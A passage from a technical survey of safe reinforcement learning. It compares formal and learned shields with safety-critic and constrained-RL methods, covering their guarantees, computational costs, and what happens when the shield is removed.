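$$V^*_{\phi}(s) = V^*_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The best return in the shielded environment equals that of the best safe policy. It is at least as high because the agent can propose that policy's actions, which the shield leaves unchanged, and it cannot be higher because the shield lets through only safe actions. Any algorithm that converges in ordinary environments with bounded rewards also converges in the shielded one. These results require the agent to start inside the kernel and the shield to stay fixed. Recovery RL does not meet the second condition because its critic and recovery policy continue to learn.

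The theorem covers the policy and the shield together, not the policy alone. On square A, a policy that always proposes "east" may be optimal with the shield but disastrous without it. In theory, with a small penalty for each blocked proposal, no optimal policy would make unsafe proposals in the states it visits. The best return would stay the same, because the agent could avoid the penalty by always proposing the replacement action. An agent that has not fully converged may still make unsafe proposals.

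A shield that is too cautious lowers the best return the agent can achieve. Suppose a robot can reach its goal safely in 50 steps by driving through a gap between two chairs, or in 80 steps by going around them. With a discount of 0.99 and a goal worth 1, the direct route is worth about 0.61 and the detour about 0.45. If the shield wrongly blocks the gap, the agent can't get more than 0.45, however long it trains.

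Perfect shields are rarely available. Oh and colleagues note that exact methods for computing them do not scale beyond about six continuous state variables, while their simulated car had more than 40 sensor readings. Their learned shields were apparently good enough, since the agents that trained with them matched or exceeded the returns of CPO and of an unshielded agent whose episodes ended after a violation. When the car had to circle quickly inside a square wall, the agent with the simulation check learned fastest and had the highest return. It probably lost less time to crashes, since driving fast near the wall often caused them. On a task where the car had to reach a goal, the shield affected learning speed less because the direct route was often already clear.

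### Shields and safety goals compared

A formal shield gives a stronger guarantee than the auxiliary-goal methods because it rules out individual violations from the first training step. SOOPER's guarantee also covers training, but it limits only the expected cost and holds only with high probability. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that most CMDP algorithms ensure safety only once training has converged.

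A shield needs more prior knowledge than a safety critic. Its model has to include everything that could affect safety, and the agent's sensors have to be accurate within known limits. A safety critic needs only examples labelled as safe or unsafe, so it can learn about dangers that nobody knows how to describe formally, such as which way a stack of blocks will topple. Safety from the start requires some prior knowledge because, as Vignola and colleagues explain, no policy can be certified as safe without assumptions about how the environment behaves.

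A formal shield avoids all violations during training, but a learned shield, like SQRL's critic, moves them to an earlier phase. Oh and colleagues count violations only while the car learns its task, not while the fallback policy and critic learn in the simulator. The results for SaGui have the same limitation.

A shield also adds computation at every step. Looking up an allowed action in a precomputed table or evaluating a critic is fast, but checking every action separately takes time proportional to the number of actions. Methods that plan ahead to find a safe action solve an optimisation problem at each step. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors sometimes left their projection method with no solution, so it needed a backup. A robot that chooses 60 actions per second has less than 17 milliseconds to choose and check each one. An agent that has learned a safe policy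 needs no extra computation after training.

Such an agent is also more likely to stay safe if the shield fails or someone removes it. Alshiekh and colleagues did not test their agents without a shield. The closest evidence comes from TU-Recovery, whose learned recovery policy works like a shield. Its task policies were still safer than an unconstrained policy when the recovery policy was switched off, so they did not depend on it completely. The auxiliary reward reduced their violations further.
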